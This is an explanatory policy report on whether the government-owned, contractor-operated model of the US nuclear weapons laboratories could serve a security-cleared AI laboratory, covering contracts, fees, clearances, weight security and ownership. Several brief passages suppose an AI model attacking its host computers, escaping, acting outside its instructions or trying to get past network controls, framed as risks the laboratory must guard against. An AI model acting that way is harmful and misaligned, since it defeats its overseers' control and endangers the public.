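# Government-owned, contractor-operated national laboratories as a model for security-cleared AI laboratories

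## How a government-owned, contractor-operated laboratory works

At a government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO) research laboratory, the government owns the land, buildings and equipment, and a private contractor employs the staff. The United States has used this arrangement since the Second World War. The best-known examples are Los Alamos and Sandia in New Mexico and Lawrence Livermore in California, which design the country's nuclear weapons. Together, these three had about 42,000 staff and $14.8 billion in funding in fiscal 2025, which ended on September 30, 2025.

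All three belong to the Department of Energy. Sixteen of the Department's seventeen national laboratories are GOCO institutions, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia's Government Owned/Contractor Operated heritage*. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is part of the Department, oversees the weapons laboratories. The Congressional Research Service (2026) describes it as a semiautonomous agency that maintains the nuclear stockpile and works on nonproliferation and nuclear emergencies.

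The government wants control over nuclear weapons research, but the people who can do it have good alternatives outside government. The weapons laboratories have faced this problem for eighty years. A cleared AI laboratory, which would develop the most capable AI with security-cleared staff under government secrecy rules, would face it too and could adopt the same government-owned, contractor-operated model. Whether it should do so depends on how the model works in detail.

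### Who owns, who employs and who answers

The government owns the land, buildings and equipment. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Lab at a Glance* (2025) lists 7,617 acres of Department of Energy land, 502 buildings and trailers, and a plant replacement cost of $37.9 billion. The equipment includes El Capitan, then the world's top-ranked supercomputer. Los Alamos covers almost 40 square miles of Department land and would cost $39.1 billion to replace, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *About the Lab*.

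A physicist at Livermore works for Lawrence Livermore National Security, LLC, rather than the federal government. This company is the laboratory's operator, meaning the company, university or joint venture that holds the contract to run it. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Lawrence Livermore National Security, LLC* (2026), Bechtel, the University of California, BWXT and Amentum manage the company together. Sandia's operator is a subsidiary of Honeywell.

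The separate company between Honeywell and Sandia National Laboratories is meant to keep the parent's commercial secrets from the laboratory and the laboratory's privileged government information from the parent. Sandia illustrated this reasoning in a diagram from the period when Lockheed Martin owned the operator. Sandia's staff worked for a subsidiary, Sandia Corporation, and were separated from Lockheed Martin's own employees by contractual filters, separate finances and rules on sharing information. An AI company that ran a government laboratory alongside its own products would need the same separation, probably between people who had worked together the year before.

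Under a long-term management and operating contract, the Department pays the operator to run the whole laboratory and reimburses its allowable costs, which are those that the contract and federal rules permit. The operator also receives a fee, part of which can depend on performance. A federal official called the contracting officer has authority to sign, change and enforce the contract and to approve or refuse costs. The Department also issues orders and manuals, known as directives, which bind an operator once they are in its contract.

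The government chooses the missions, and the operator decides how to carry them out within government directives. The government generally pays if the roof fails or an experiment costs more than expected. If the operator manages badly, it can lose fee income and eventually the contract. Federal law also indemnifies operators against claims from a nuclear accident, but that protection would not cover damage from an AI model.

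NNSA keeps a small field office of federal staff for each laboratory. The Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification Laboratory Tables* (2026) show $57 million for the three field offices in fiscal 2026, equal to about 0.5 percent of the $11.0 billion in Department money for the three laboratories. Officials in Washington also supervise the laboratories, so the full cost of supervision is higher, but the ratio clearly shows that the operator does nearly all the day-to-day managing.

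### One dollar from Congress to a salary

Money that Congress votes for nuclear weapons work goes first into an NNSA account called Weapons Activities, which held $20.4 billion for fiscal 2026, according to the trade newsletter Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026). About $3.9 billion of that came from a special budget law and the rest from the ordinary annual process.

NNSA divides the account among the laboratories, the factories that make and assemble weapons parts, and its other programs. It makes Los Alamos's share available for particular programs under the management and operating contract, and the operator, Triad National Security, spends the money on those programs. Triad employs the laboratory's researchers and pays their salaries, although nearly all of that money comes from federal appropriations. A salary that meets the rules on pay is an allowable cost, which the government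 bears.

Los Alamos National Laboratory spent about 39% of its budget on salaries in fiscal year 2025. The laboratory's *Laboratory economic impact FY 2025* (2026) gives a budget of $5.28 billion and salaries of $2.04 billion, an average of about $124,000 for each of its 16,487 employees. The salary total covers all staff, so the share that went to researchers is smaller. Another 14% of the budget went to businesses in New Mexico.

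Some of the money comes from outside NNSA and the Department of Energy. Sandia National Laboratories received $1.6 billion of its $5.77 billion in fiscal 2025 for Strategic Partnership Projects, which are mostly work for other agencies. The Department of Defense alone supplied $1.36 billion. Customers outside the federal government supplied $51 million, less than 1 percent of Sandia's total. Congress and a handful of agencies therefore decide each year how large the laboratory will be, which would alarm a company that depends on selling access to its AI models.

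### The two alternatives

The government could run the laboratory itself. The Department of Energy does this at one laboratory, the National Energy Technology Laboratory, where the researchers are federal employees. Federal managers can direct them without going through a contract, and the government pays no operator's fee. But civil-service rules then govern hiring and pay, which would hurt most in a field where private employers compete hard for few people.

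The government could also leave everything in private hands and act as a customer. Most defense manufacturers own their plants and employ their own staff, even for classified work. Frontier AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models, are also private. They hold their own model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, so controlling them matters far more than controlling the building.

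A GOCO laboratory sits between these arrangements, and it appeals to the government mainly because the operator can be replaced. If a private supplier disappoints, the government can stop buying from it, but is then left without a laboratory. At Sandia, the government replaced the operator in 1993 and again in 2017, and kept the site and the equipment both times. This works because the valuable things remain at the laboratory. For AI, it would work only if the government also held the weights, the code and the computers, and if the researchers agreed to stay on under a new employer.

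Sandia National Laboratories says that GOCO status frees private-sector methods from bureaucratic restrictions and largely insulates scientists from political pressure, so that they can speak as honest brokers. Sandia is praising its own arrangement, and the insulation can only be partial because the Department that receives the advice also sets the fee and awards the contract. The claim that the model helps keep good staff has somewhat better support, because it is backed by a panel outside the operator. In July 1992 the Secretary of Energy Advisory Board, which advises the head of the Department, called the GOCO relationship "a major factor in maintaining high-quality scientific and technical personnel", as quoted in Sandia's *GOCO Heritage*. This is the panel's judgment, however, and not a measured comparison with a government-run laboratory.

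A federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) is a privately run body with a long-term tie to one sponsoring agency and limits on commercial work. The weapons laboratories are all FFRDCs, but the term does not specify who owns the property, and some FFRDCs work in buildings that their operators own or rent. A cleared AI laboratory could therefore be an FFRDC without being a GOCO laboratory. This arrangement might appeal to a government that wanted the close relationship but had no data center to offer.

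### How the three laboratories began

The model arose from an urgent need for munitions. In 1940 the government's arsenals could make only a small fraction of what a world war would require, so the government paid for new plants, kept title to them and brought in manufacturers to run them. Private firms could hire workers immediately, without civil-service procedures.

The Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the atomic bomb, applied the same idea to research. It established Los Alamos in 1943 and asked the University of California to operate it. The government owned the site, buildings and equipment, and the university supplied the employees and managers. This arrangement let the university recruit physicists as it normally did while the Army guarded the site. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 transferred the program to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, which kept the contractors.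 The Commission's weapons work later passed to a short-lived agency and then, in 1977, to the Department of Energy.

Sandia grew out of a Los Alamos division that handled the engineering and assembly of weapons. The University of California ran it at first. In 1949 President Truman asked the telephone company AT&T to take over, and its manufacturing arm, Western Electric, set up Sandia Corporation to do so. The choice made sense because turning a physics design into a reliable product in quantity was closer to Western Electric's business than to a university's. Lockheed Martin took over in 1993 and Honeywell in 2017. NNSA has extended Honeywell's contract by up to ten years, so it could run to April 2037, according to Defense Daily's *NNSA Extends Sandia Management Contract By Up to 10 Years*.

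Livermore opened in 1952. According to *Lawrence Livermore Lab*, by the advocacy group Nuclear Watch New Mexico, the physicists Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence pressed for it to speed up work on the hydrogen bomb and to give the designers at Los Alamos a competitor. The government thus deliberately paid for two design laboratories, both operated by the University of California. A single national AI laboratory would have no such rival to check its work, whereas private AI developers already compete with one another.

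### The laboratories today

| Laboratory | Operator | Staff | Budget, fiscal 2025 | Main location | Source of figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos | Triad National Security, LLC | 16,487 (fiscal 2025) | $5.28 billion | Los Alamos, New Mexico | Los Alamos National Laboratory, January 2026 |
| Lawrence Livermore | Lawrence Livermore National Security, LLC | 9,340 (October 1, 2025) | $3.71 billion | Livermore, California | Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, November 2025 |
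| Sandia | National Technology and Engineering Solutions of Sandia, LLC (Honeywell) | 16,320 (September 30, 2025) | $5.77 billion | Albuquerque, New Mexico, with a second site in Livermore | Sandia National Laboratories, fiscal 2025 |

The staff numbers are not strictly comparable, so the table is only a rough guide to size. Sandia counts full-time equivalents on a single day, including students. The Los Alamos figure is for the fiscal year, and the laboratory's undated overview gives a lower figure for Triad's workforce, about 13,200. The budgets include work for other agencies, so they are higher than the Department of Energy's own figures for the same laboratories.

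### Secrets and clearances

These laboratories are unusual employers mostly because of the secrecy rules, which have their own vocabulary. Restricted Data is information about nuclear weapons and related subjects that the Atomic Energy Act makes secret, whoever produces it. A private citizen who works out a bomb design at home has produced Restricted Data, even without a government contract or an official's decision to classify the work.

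AI has no counterpart to this. Ordinary classification covers information that the government owns, produces or controls. A training method that a private company invents with its own money is normally the company's trade secret, and the company can publish it. The government would need a contract, a transfer of ownership or a new law to bring the method under secrecy rules.

To see Restricted Data, a person needs a clearance from the Department of Energy. Top Secret information and the most sensitive weapons information require a Q clearance, while less sensitive material requires only the lower L clearance. Officials grant either only after a background investigation. The holder must also have a need-to-know, meaning that their job requires the particular information. A Q-cleared engineer who works on one component has no right to browse the design of another, whereas some software companies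 let most engineers search most of the code.

A hypothetical AI developer shows how the model might fit. It has 4,000 staff, 1,500 of them in posts that would need a Q clearance. Of those 1,500, 500 are not US citizens, and a Q clearance ordinarily requires citizenship. Three hundred of the 1,500 earn $2 million a year each, including $1.5 million in shares. Their pay totals $600 million a year, equal to 29 percent of the salaries Los Alamos pays its entire workforce, and a government-owned laboratory has no shares to give them.

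The government could formally create a GOCO laboratory by buying the hypothetical developer's buildings and signing a contract with its managers. But it might not have the researchers, or a product that anyone outside government was allowed to buy. Which parts of the weapons laboratories' arrangement would work for AI, and which work only because the subject is nuclear weapons?

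## Deciding what a cleared AI laboratory is for

The founders of Los Alamos knew what they were building and who would own it. A frontier AI developer's position is less clear, because it sells access to a single model that can write software, help a biologist and look for weaknesses in a power company's network. The government has to decide what belongs inside a cleared laboratory before anyone drafts a contract or secures a site.

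Model weights are the most obvious thing for a cleared AI laboratory to protect, but training methods matter almost as much. A rival who learns them can train its own model, and engineers can remember some of them. But a government might care less about theft than about who decides when a dangerous model goes on sale, or about having its own experts who can test one. These purposes call for different institutions, and only some of the purposes require a GOCO laboratory.

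### Five levels of attacker

In 2024 RAND, a nonprofit research organization, published a scale of five security levels for model weights, each defined by the attackers a developer can probably stop. Security level 1, or SL1, covers amateurs, and SL2 covers professionals who look for easy targets. SL3 covers criminal syndicates and dishonest insiders. SL4 covers ordinary operations by the most capable state hacking organizations, and SL5 covers their top-priority operations.

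Choosing a security level therefore means deciding which attackers the laboratory must be able to stop. No company had reached SL3 by September 2024, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024). That assessment is two years old, a long time in this industry, but the gap it describes is large. A developer below SL3 cannot count on stopping a criminal gang, let alone a foreign intelligence service. Belfield expects companies to need support from their own country's security agencies, especially at SL4 and SL5.

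*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) reports RAND's claim that preventing theft by a determined state may be impossible without government assistance. This does not imply that the government must own the laboratory, because a private company can receive such assistance on its own premises. The assistance could consist of classified warnings about planned attacks, background checks on staff, or federal teams that try to break in and report what they find.

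Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, goes much further in *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), arguing that security alone nearly settles the case for a government project. He thinks a private company probably cannot withstand the full force of Chinese espionage. Researchers would have to accept extreme vetting and constant monitoring, and work in a SCIF, a room or building that the government has accredited for intelligence secrets. The government would also protect the data centers.

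Most of that list is compatible with private ownership, as defense manufacturers already show. Physical protection of the data centers comes closest to requiring a government site, but the government could guard a building it did not own.

A guarded site also protects only what stays there. A developer with many customers may run copies of a model in several data centers, and every copy is a target. The laboratory would be most useful for models that nobody has released yet, models that the government never wants released, and research on training methods. A plan to keep the developer's best-selling model at the laboratory while still selling it everywhere would also need a way to protect the copies held elsewhere.

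An attack may also come from the model itself. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) includes among its priorities the study of AI systems that attack the computers they run on. Guards and background checks, which the weapons laboratories do well, would not help much against such an attack. The laboratory would need networks that limit what its own models can reach.

### What inspectors could do without a new laboratory

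RAND returned to the subject in 2025, this time asking how the government could get private developers to adopt better security. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) examined seven American security regimes, in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and interviewed experts from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. They found that a working regime needs a capable body in charge, clear requirements, a way to check compliance, and penalties, and that companies leave gaps where any of these is weak.

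They developed four options from this. Under the strictest, Congress would create an institute in the Department of Commerce with power over every developer of high-risk models. The institute would inspect developers and test their security by trying to break in, and it could suspend their operations. Under the second, only developers who met the standard could sell to federal agencies. Under the third, an industry consortium would certify its members. The fourth would leave companies to regulate themselves, with government help on standards, threat intelligence, penetration testing and staff vetting.

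Mitch and colleagues rate the first option high on security and likely compliance, but worst on the burden to industry. They rate self-regulation low on security and likely compliance, but best on burden. These ratings are judgments, since nobody has tried any of the regimes on AI developers. The researchers do not name an overall winner. They say that strict standards and a government-led regime may be justified if decision-makers think frontier AI could eventually cause catastrophic harm, and that a lighter arrangement may be justified if they think the danger is milder.

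All four options leave the developer in private hands, including the one that aims to defend against foreign states. Anyone who proposes a GOCO laboratory purely to stop theft should compare it with compulsory standards and federal inspectors, which would cost the government far less than a new institution. Comparing it only with today's voluntary promises makes the case for it look stronger than it is. The GOCO model adds government ownership, which would let the government decide what the laboratory builds, keep the result, and replace the managers.

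### Proposals for a national project

The best-known call for a national project came in the 2024 annual report of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress. The commission urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in every kind of mental work. Energy Secretary Chris Wright made the same comparison in February 2025, calling the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" (Gibbons 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*). An official acting on either phrase would still have to decide who owns the computers and who employs the staff.

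Aschenbrenner gives more detail, mainly as a forecast. He expects some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. The leading developers would merge, more or less voluntarily, and Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power. A core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure location. He compares the legal relationship to the Department of Defense's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and suggests there might be a joint venture among cloud companies, AI developers and the government. He also notes that companies make components for nuclear weapons but may never possess a finished one, so his project would leave far more in private hands than the nuclear program does.

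Aschenbrenner's second argument is that neither a chief executive nor a nonprofit board should have the final say over something as powerful as an arsenal. He would rather rely on the courts, laws and military norms that have restrained the armed forces for generations. This argument would hold even if the companies fixed their security, and it is a better reason for government ownership than the risk of theft. He admits he is not confident that a government project would be competent.

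Hastings-Woodhouse assumes that the government has already centralized AGI development under its direct control, takes no position on whether it should, and asks what would make the project less dangerous. Her proposals include a board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress to stop the training of a new model. Staff could trigger an emergency pause and would have a protected channel for dissent. Technical teams would report at regular intervals, whenever the effective computing power behind a model had grown by a set amount, and whenever a model showed an ability listed as dangerous.

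She borrows from CRITIC for urgent warnings. CRITIC is a government system that has carried critical intelligence to the President and other top officials since 1959. In its first year, it cut the delay in reaching the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. A GOCO contract could require the reports and the warning system, but the board's veto would need an act of Congress, and an operator eager to earn its fee would have little reason to ask for one.

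Hastings-Woodhouse also describes a route to central control without formal nationalization. Under the Defense Production Act, the President can compel companies to accept contracts for national defense and can direct scarce supplies. A government project could in principle take so many of the advanced chips that nobody else could train a frontier model. She notes that it is contested whether this would work without approval from Congress or the courts.

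The project could include American allies. Belfield proposes a partnership between the United States, allied governments and companies to carry out frontier training runs at heavily secured facilities. It would begin with a pilot, attract more investment if the pilot went well, and later absorb the remaining projects. Members would join partly to get access to advanced chips. His argument depends on the cost of training. If computing power continues to drive progress, a training run in 2030 could need 5 gigawatts of electricity and cumulative investment of hundreds of billions of dollars, more than almost any single company could provide. He concedes that the case would be much weaker if a cheaper way of making progress emerged.

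The citizenship rule for Q clearances would complicate an allied laboratory. The partners would have to agree on a clearance of their own or divide the work by nationality. Either is possible, but they would have to settle the arrangement before any British or Japanese researcher started work.

### A smaller laboratory for testing

The most practical and least ambitious proposal is the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, which describes an FFRDC under the Department of Commerce. Its staff would test models, develop standards, look for security flaws in American and foreign systems, and advise on export controls, but would not train frontier models. Some staff would need clearances, for example to check whether a model could leak particular secrets, but much of the work would be unclassified.

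This laboratory would be small. The Federation suggests a prototype with dozens of researchers and support staff, costing a few tens of millions of dollars a year. It compares the full version to the Software Engineering Institute, an existing FFRDC with about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million. The government could easily afford a budget of that size, but it would not be enough to train frontier models.

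The Federation wants an FFRDC because it could help with hiring. It reports that new PhDs often receive twice the federal pay cap at AI companies, and that senior researchers receive at least five times the cap. An FFRDC is outside the civil-service rules and could offer the freedom to publish, which some industry researchers lack. The freedom to publish could reasonably attract researchers to a center that studies other organizations' models, but a secret laboratory that trained its own models could not offer it.

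Federal rules set tests for creating an FFRDC, and these would be harder for a frontier laboratory to pass than for the Federation's testing center:

- The agency must show that existing sources cannot meet the need. Private companies already train frontier models, so the agency would have to argue that they cannot do it securely enough, or under enough public control.
- The government must have enough expertise of its own to judge the work. For a testing center, the Federation nominates the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small office within Commerce. Judging a frontier training program would take many more people.
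- The operator must be free of organizational conflicts of interest. A company that ran the laboratory while selling rival models would have a conflict on its first day.

The process is also slow. The agency must publish at least three notices over 90 days, and a White House procurement office reviews the plan. Commerce's existing cybersecurity center took 17 months from the first notice in April 2013 to a signed contract in September 2014. A standards body can tolerate that delay, but a laboratory meant to keep up with the frontier could open a generation or more behind.

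Gekker and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other fields to rank priorities for AI security. A national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI assets ranked first in importance, and partnerships in which government and private developers invest together in security ranked sixth. The list also includes hardware that protects weights while the model is running, which would make developers less reliant on guards and vetted staff.

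Several of the authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers and governments, and they disclose that the recommended partnerships could expand its market. RAND had independent reviewers check for bias on this point. The partnerships could draw on the weapons laboratories, which already work with AI companies, without turning any developer into a weapons laboratory.

### Who proposes a GOCO laboratory

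None of these authors clearly advocates the GOCO form. The Commission and Wright invoke the Manhattan Project for its urgency and scale. Aschenbrenner also invokes it, but describes something closer to a defense contract. Hastings-Woodhouse analyzes direct government control, which would fit a federally run laboratory at least as well as a contractor-run one. Belfield's partnership could take the GOCO form, but calling it a partnership does not establish who owns the site. The Federation comes closest because it specifies the sponsor, the legal category and the kind of operator, but it does not specify government ownership, and its laboratory could rent its computers from a cloud company.

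The Manhattan Project's laboratory at Los Alamos was a GOCO laboratory from the start, so people who call for a new Manhattan Project are in effect calling for a GOCO laboratory, unless they mean only that the new project should be large, fast and secret.

Other politicians and commentators want a different kind of public ownership. In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders was proposing government equity in AI and President Trump was considering public stakes, while Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks warned against nationalization (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*). In October, Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* argued for full nationalization. A shareholding would bring the government money and perhaps votes, but it would not move any copy of the weights to a safer place.

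### The case for leaving the companies alone

In the 1940s the government started the atomic bomb project, paid for it and hired nearly everyone who understood the work. With AI, the experts, patents and money are private. Poneman (2024), a former Deputy Secretary of Energy, makes this point in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa* and adds that governments have already lost the chance to monopolize the technology. Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* calls the two projects polar opposites for the same reason.

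Proponents of what they call soft nationalization say the frontier AI industry has more than $1 trillion in private funding and tens of thousands of workers. Some of the leading teams are part of companies such as Google and Meta, whose long-term plans depend on them. The proponents predict that pulling those teams out would damage the industry the government wanted to secure, because it would wreck shareholder value, bring years of lawsuits and end the competition that they believe helped put the United States ahead.

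The government could get most of what it wants by increasing its control over AI companies in stages. It could station officials inside the companies, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at power plants. It could also require clearances for key staff, approve large training runs in advance, or take a special share that carries a veto. Each step is cheaper than a takeover and easier to reverse. Outright nationalization would remain a last resort. The government has taken drastic action before, as when it took a majority stake in General Motors in 2009.

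This is persuasive about buying out Google but less so about a GOCO laboratory, because the government could build one without taking over a company. It would put up the buildings, buy the computers and hire an operator, as it did in New Mexico. Private funding would still be an obstacle, because the new laboratory would have to compete for researchers and chips with those companies, which have more to offer.

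Bostrom (2025) argues in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that the government should promise not to nationalize at all. Under his model, one or more companies develop AGI, and people and governments around the world buy shares, including governments the United States regards as rivals. The host government still regulates the companies and can block a dangerous product, insist on vetting technical staff and impose measures against espionage. Bostrom reasons that property law is old and well tested, whereas any special institution for AGI would be new. Rivals who own part of the project also have less reason to race against or sabotage it.

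He also argues that an American government project would be unfair because it would shut out the roughly 95.8% of the world's population who aren't American. Even if every American had an equal stake, he puts the project at about 0.96 on the Gini index, where 0 is perfect equality and 1 means that one person has everything. He estimates that world stock ownership is at perhaps 0.90 to 0.92, so the project would be slightly more unequal, though both distributions are extremely unequal.

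Bostrom points to defense companies as evidence that control does not require ownership. The government clears their staff, places its own employees in their plants, restricts what they may share with foreigners and is their main customer. But his model conflicts with cleared work in two ways. He wants foreign investors to have votes, and American security rules can limit their votes and access to information. A security officer at Los Alamos would also object strongly to his suggestion to spread data centers across several countries, as far as security allows, so that no government can seize them all.

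Gibbons criticizes the nuclear comparison itself, though she finds some use in it. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and most Americans are uncomfortable with that. The heads of AI companies also make decisions alone that could harm millions of people. But that harm would come later, after strangers obtained and misused a released model, and nuclear weapons have no equivalent of a public release.

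The weapons laboratories' rules assume that the product never goes on sale, so they offer a GOCO AI laboratory little guidance on when to release a model, to whom, and with which safeguards. Government ownership would move the release decision from a chief executive to an official, but would not necessarily involve more people in it. Anyone attracted by Aschenbrenner's argument about command should want a rule about who must agree before a release, which no form of ownership provides.

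### What the companies might accept

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said in March 2026 that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", and that he had long thought so. He added that this did not seem very likely on the current path, according to Futurism. He also called a close partnership between governments and AI companies "super important" (Cassel, *Sam Altman wonders*).

Altman was speaking during a dispute between Anthropic and the Department of Defense over military contracts, in which officials had threatened to use the Defense Production Act. Alex Karp, the head of the defense software company Palantir, had just warned that AI companies that refused to help the military would bring nationalization on themselves. The journalist Casey Newton thought Altman was trying to avoid a takeover, at least for now, which seems right. Altman's remarks are evidence that the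 head of a leading developer finds the idea respectable, but not that he would hand over the weights.

### Choosing an arrangement

How much the invented developer, with its 4,000 staff, would have to change depends on the government's purpose. If the government wants only to test models, the developer can stay as it is and give a testing center access to them. If the government wants to guard unreleased models and the research behind them, the 1,500 people in posts that would need a Q clearance have to work inside the fence, while the other 2,500 continue serving customers outside it. Non-citizens now hold a third of the posts that would need clearance, and those would start empty unless the government made exceptions.

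Suppose the government wants only a core team, as Aschenbrenner imagines, and takes the 300 best-paid people. Their pay of $600 million a year is more than four times the budget of the Software Engineering Institute. They keep their shares if they remain company employees and merely work at a secure government site, but if they move to a GOCO operator, somebody has to replace $450 million a year in shares or persuade them to do without it.

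To protect against theft, a sensible government would therefore begin with compulsory standards and cleared facilities at private companies, and add a secure government site for the most sensitive training runs. A GOCO laboratory makes sense if the government wants to own the models and decide what they are for, and is willing to accept delays and the loss of some recruits. An FFRDC suits testing and advice. The ratings below are judgments, and a well-run example of any option could outperform a badly run example of another.

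| Option | Theft protection | Speed | Pay freedom | Public control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOCO laboratory | High for work that stays on site, if the government also holds the weights | Slow: site, contract, operator and clearances all come first | Limited: federal cost rules apply and there are no shares | High: the government owns the assets and can replace the operator |
| FFRDC on premises that the government does not own | Medium: depends on the site and the contract | About 18 months to set up, then moderate | Better than the civil service, but no shares | Medium: the agency sets the mission, but the operator may control the premises |
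| Private company with cleared facilities | Medium: good inside the cleared rooms, weaker for commercial copies | Fastest: the staff and computers are already in place | Full, including shares | Low to medium: depends on contracts and regulation |
| Secure government site used by companies | High for work that stays on site, weaker for copies elsewhere | Moderate: the site takes time, but the companies stay intact | Full, including shares | Medium: the government controls access to the site, while companies keep their models |

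## Writing the contract and choosing the operator

A government that wants to own the models and be able to replace the managers has to write both powers into a contract and find an operator willing to sign it. A good starting point is the Los Alamos contract, which NNSA awarded to Triad National Security in June 2018 and has since modified more than 200 times, often only to add money. The version current in January 2026, NNSA's *Solicitation, Offer and Award*, is more than 200 pages long, but only some of its clauses would matter much to an AI laboratory.

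### Scope and length

Triad's contract for Los Alamos covers the "efficient, effective, and safe management and operation" of the entire laboratory, with details in an attached statement of work. Such a broad task lets NNSA redirect the research without holding a new competition. It would also suit an AI laboratory, because nobody can list next year's experiments in advance. But the contract for an AI laboratory should state whether the operator may train frontier models or only test them, and whether other agencies may use the results, so that the operator doesn't end up choosing the laboratory's purpose.

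Triad had four months to take over, for a fixed price of $12.4 million, and then a five-year base term. NNSA could then extend the contract by one year at a time, up to five times. Each extension is "a unilateral decision made by NNSA", so Triad cannot refuse one.

Single-year options would let NNSA drop a poor operator at the end of any year. NNSA gave up most of those chances at Los Alamos by exercising all five options at once, which keeps Triad there until October 2028, according to GovConWire's *NNSA Extends Triad National Security's Los Alamos Lab O&M Contract Period*. It did the same at Sandia in April 2022. NNSA (2022) cited price and past performance, but above all "the immediate need for continuity of performance". An AI laboratory in the middle of a large training run would also need continuity, so its sponsor would probably make the same choice.

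### Costs and fee

The government's duty to reimburse Triad is "subject to the availability of funds appropriated by the Congress". Under the same term, an AI laboratory could run short of money during a training run that took months to prepare. Federal rules also limit how much of an executive's pay the government will reimburse.

Triad receives a fixed fee in monthly installments, and NNSA decides after each year how much of an additional award fee it has earned. In its first year, Triad earned $33.1 million of a possible $40.8 million, of which $18.0 million was fixed. In the year from November 2023, it earned $47.2 million of a possible $49.7 million. More than half of Triad's available fee depends on performance, compared with 29 percent of Honeywell's at Sandia, according to NNSA's *Contract No. DE-NA0003525 Modification No. 0144* (2022).

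NNSA set Triad's fee for all ten years when it awarded the contract, and the laboratory then grew much faster than expected. The original estimate was $25 billion over ten years, but NNSA had committed $32.1 billion by the end of January 2026, with nearly three years to go. Triad cannot ask for a larger fee because of this growth, since changes that the government orders "shall not warrant an equitable adjustment to fee". The operator therefore has no reason to inflate the budget. But if the government told the operator of an AI laboratory to double its computing capacity, the operator would take on more work and more risk for the same fee.

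The fee rules would also affect a cloud company that joined with others to run the laboratory. The members of a joint venture share a single fee pool, and "no separate fee or profit will be paid on subcontracts with team members". Exceptions include commercial products and services that a member wins a competition to supply. Computing capacity could well qualify, and the profit on it might be many times the company's share of the fee. The operator would then be advising the government on how much computing to buy while also selling it the computing.

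Triad can earn at most $489 million in fees over ten years for its work for the Department. That is less than the hypothetical developer pays its 300 best-paid people in one year. A fee of this size is unlikely to attract an AI company or replace its researchers' stock.

### Who would own the weights

Government ownership of the site is straightforward. The University of California runs Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which does unclassified science, under the Department of Energy's *Contract No. DE-AC02-05CH11231*. Under that contract, the Department furnishes "Government-owned or leased land, buildings, utilities, equipment and other facilities". The Department's standard property clause also gives the government title to equipment that the operator buys and charges to the contract, so the government would own an AI laboratory's chips. The words "or leased" would let the laboratory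 begin work in a rented data center while the government built its own.

The government's ownership of the computers does not settle who owns the weights stored on them. The Department's standard clause on rights in data gives the government ownership of technical data and software that the operator first produces under the contract. Weights from a training run at the laboratory would probably count as one or the other. But the clause dates from 2000, and its drafters were not thinking about files that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to produce and contain most of a laboratory's value.

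The clause also lets the Department allow an operator to claim copyright in software and license it to companies, while the government keeps the right to use it. The Department does this because it wants its laboratories' work to reach the market. This is sensible for a program that models airflow around a truck, but it would be dangerous for a frontier model, because the operator could sell a model that the government had paid to train.

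The contract should therefore explicitly give the government title to the final weights, the copies saved during training, the training code and the records needed to repeat the run. The operator should not be allowed to keep or license a copy without written approval from a senior official. The contract should also address purchasing files. Triad owns its official procurement files, and at an AI laboratory those could reveal how many chips the government has and where they are.

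A company owns the weights it trained before the contract began until someone buys or licenses them. If the laboratory trains that model further, the new weights contain both parties' work, and neither can separate its contribution. The government needs to settle the rights to the new weights before that training begins. Otherwise, the company could block the government from moving the new model to another operator, which would make the power to replace the operator of little use.

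Inventions follow different rules from data. An operator can often take title to an invention made at the laboratory, while the government keeps a free license to use it. Triad's contract contains the patent clause for profit-making operators, although Triad's three members are the nonprofit research institute Battelle, the University of California and the Texas A&M University System. At an AI laboratory, an ordinary patent on a training method would publish the method, so the operator should need permission before filing for one.

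### Accidents and emergencies

Indemnities are usually limited to money already appropriated, but the nuclear indemnity is important enough to be exempt. No operator could insure itself against a nuclear accident, and an AI company's lawyers would ask for the same protection against, for example, an escaped model that shut down hospitals.

Triad's contract has a second indemnity that would be easier to adapt. It rests on Public Law 85-804, a 1958 law that lets agencies protect national defense contractors against exceptional dangers, and the contract defines "unusually hazardous or nuclear risk". The drafters of an AI contract could add to that definition theft of the weights, or damage by a model that acted outside its instructions. They should do so carefully, because an operator that bears none of the cost of an accident has less reason to prevent one, and a model can cause harm in far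 more places than a reactor can.

Triad is a company set up to run Los Alamos, so it has little money of its own to pay a claim. Its three members therefore guarantee its performance, and each can be liable for the whole contract. The same guarantee would expose an AI developer's commercial business to the laboratory's failures, and its shareholders might reasonably want to know what they would get in return.

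The contract also provides two ways to halt work. The contracting officer can stop any part of it for 90 days by written order, and must then lift the order or end that work. In an emergency, any federal or Triad employee can tell Triad to stop an activity that is "imminently dangerous to the life or health" of workers or the public. Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal for an emergency pause that staff could trigger has a precedent in this ordinary weapons contract. But a training run rarely looks imminently dangerous, so an AI contract would have to list the events that justify a halt, such as a model's attempt to get past its network controls.

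### Conflicts of interest

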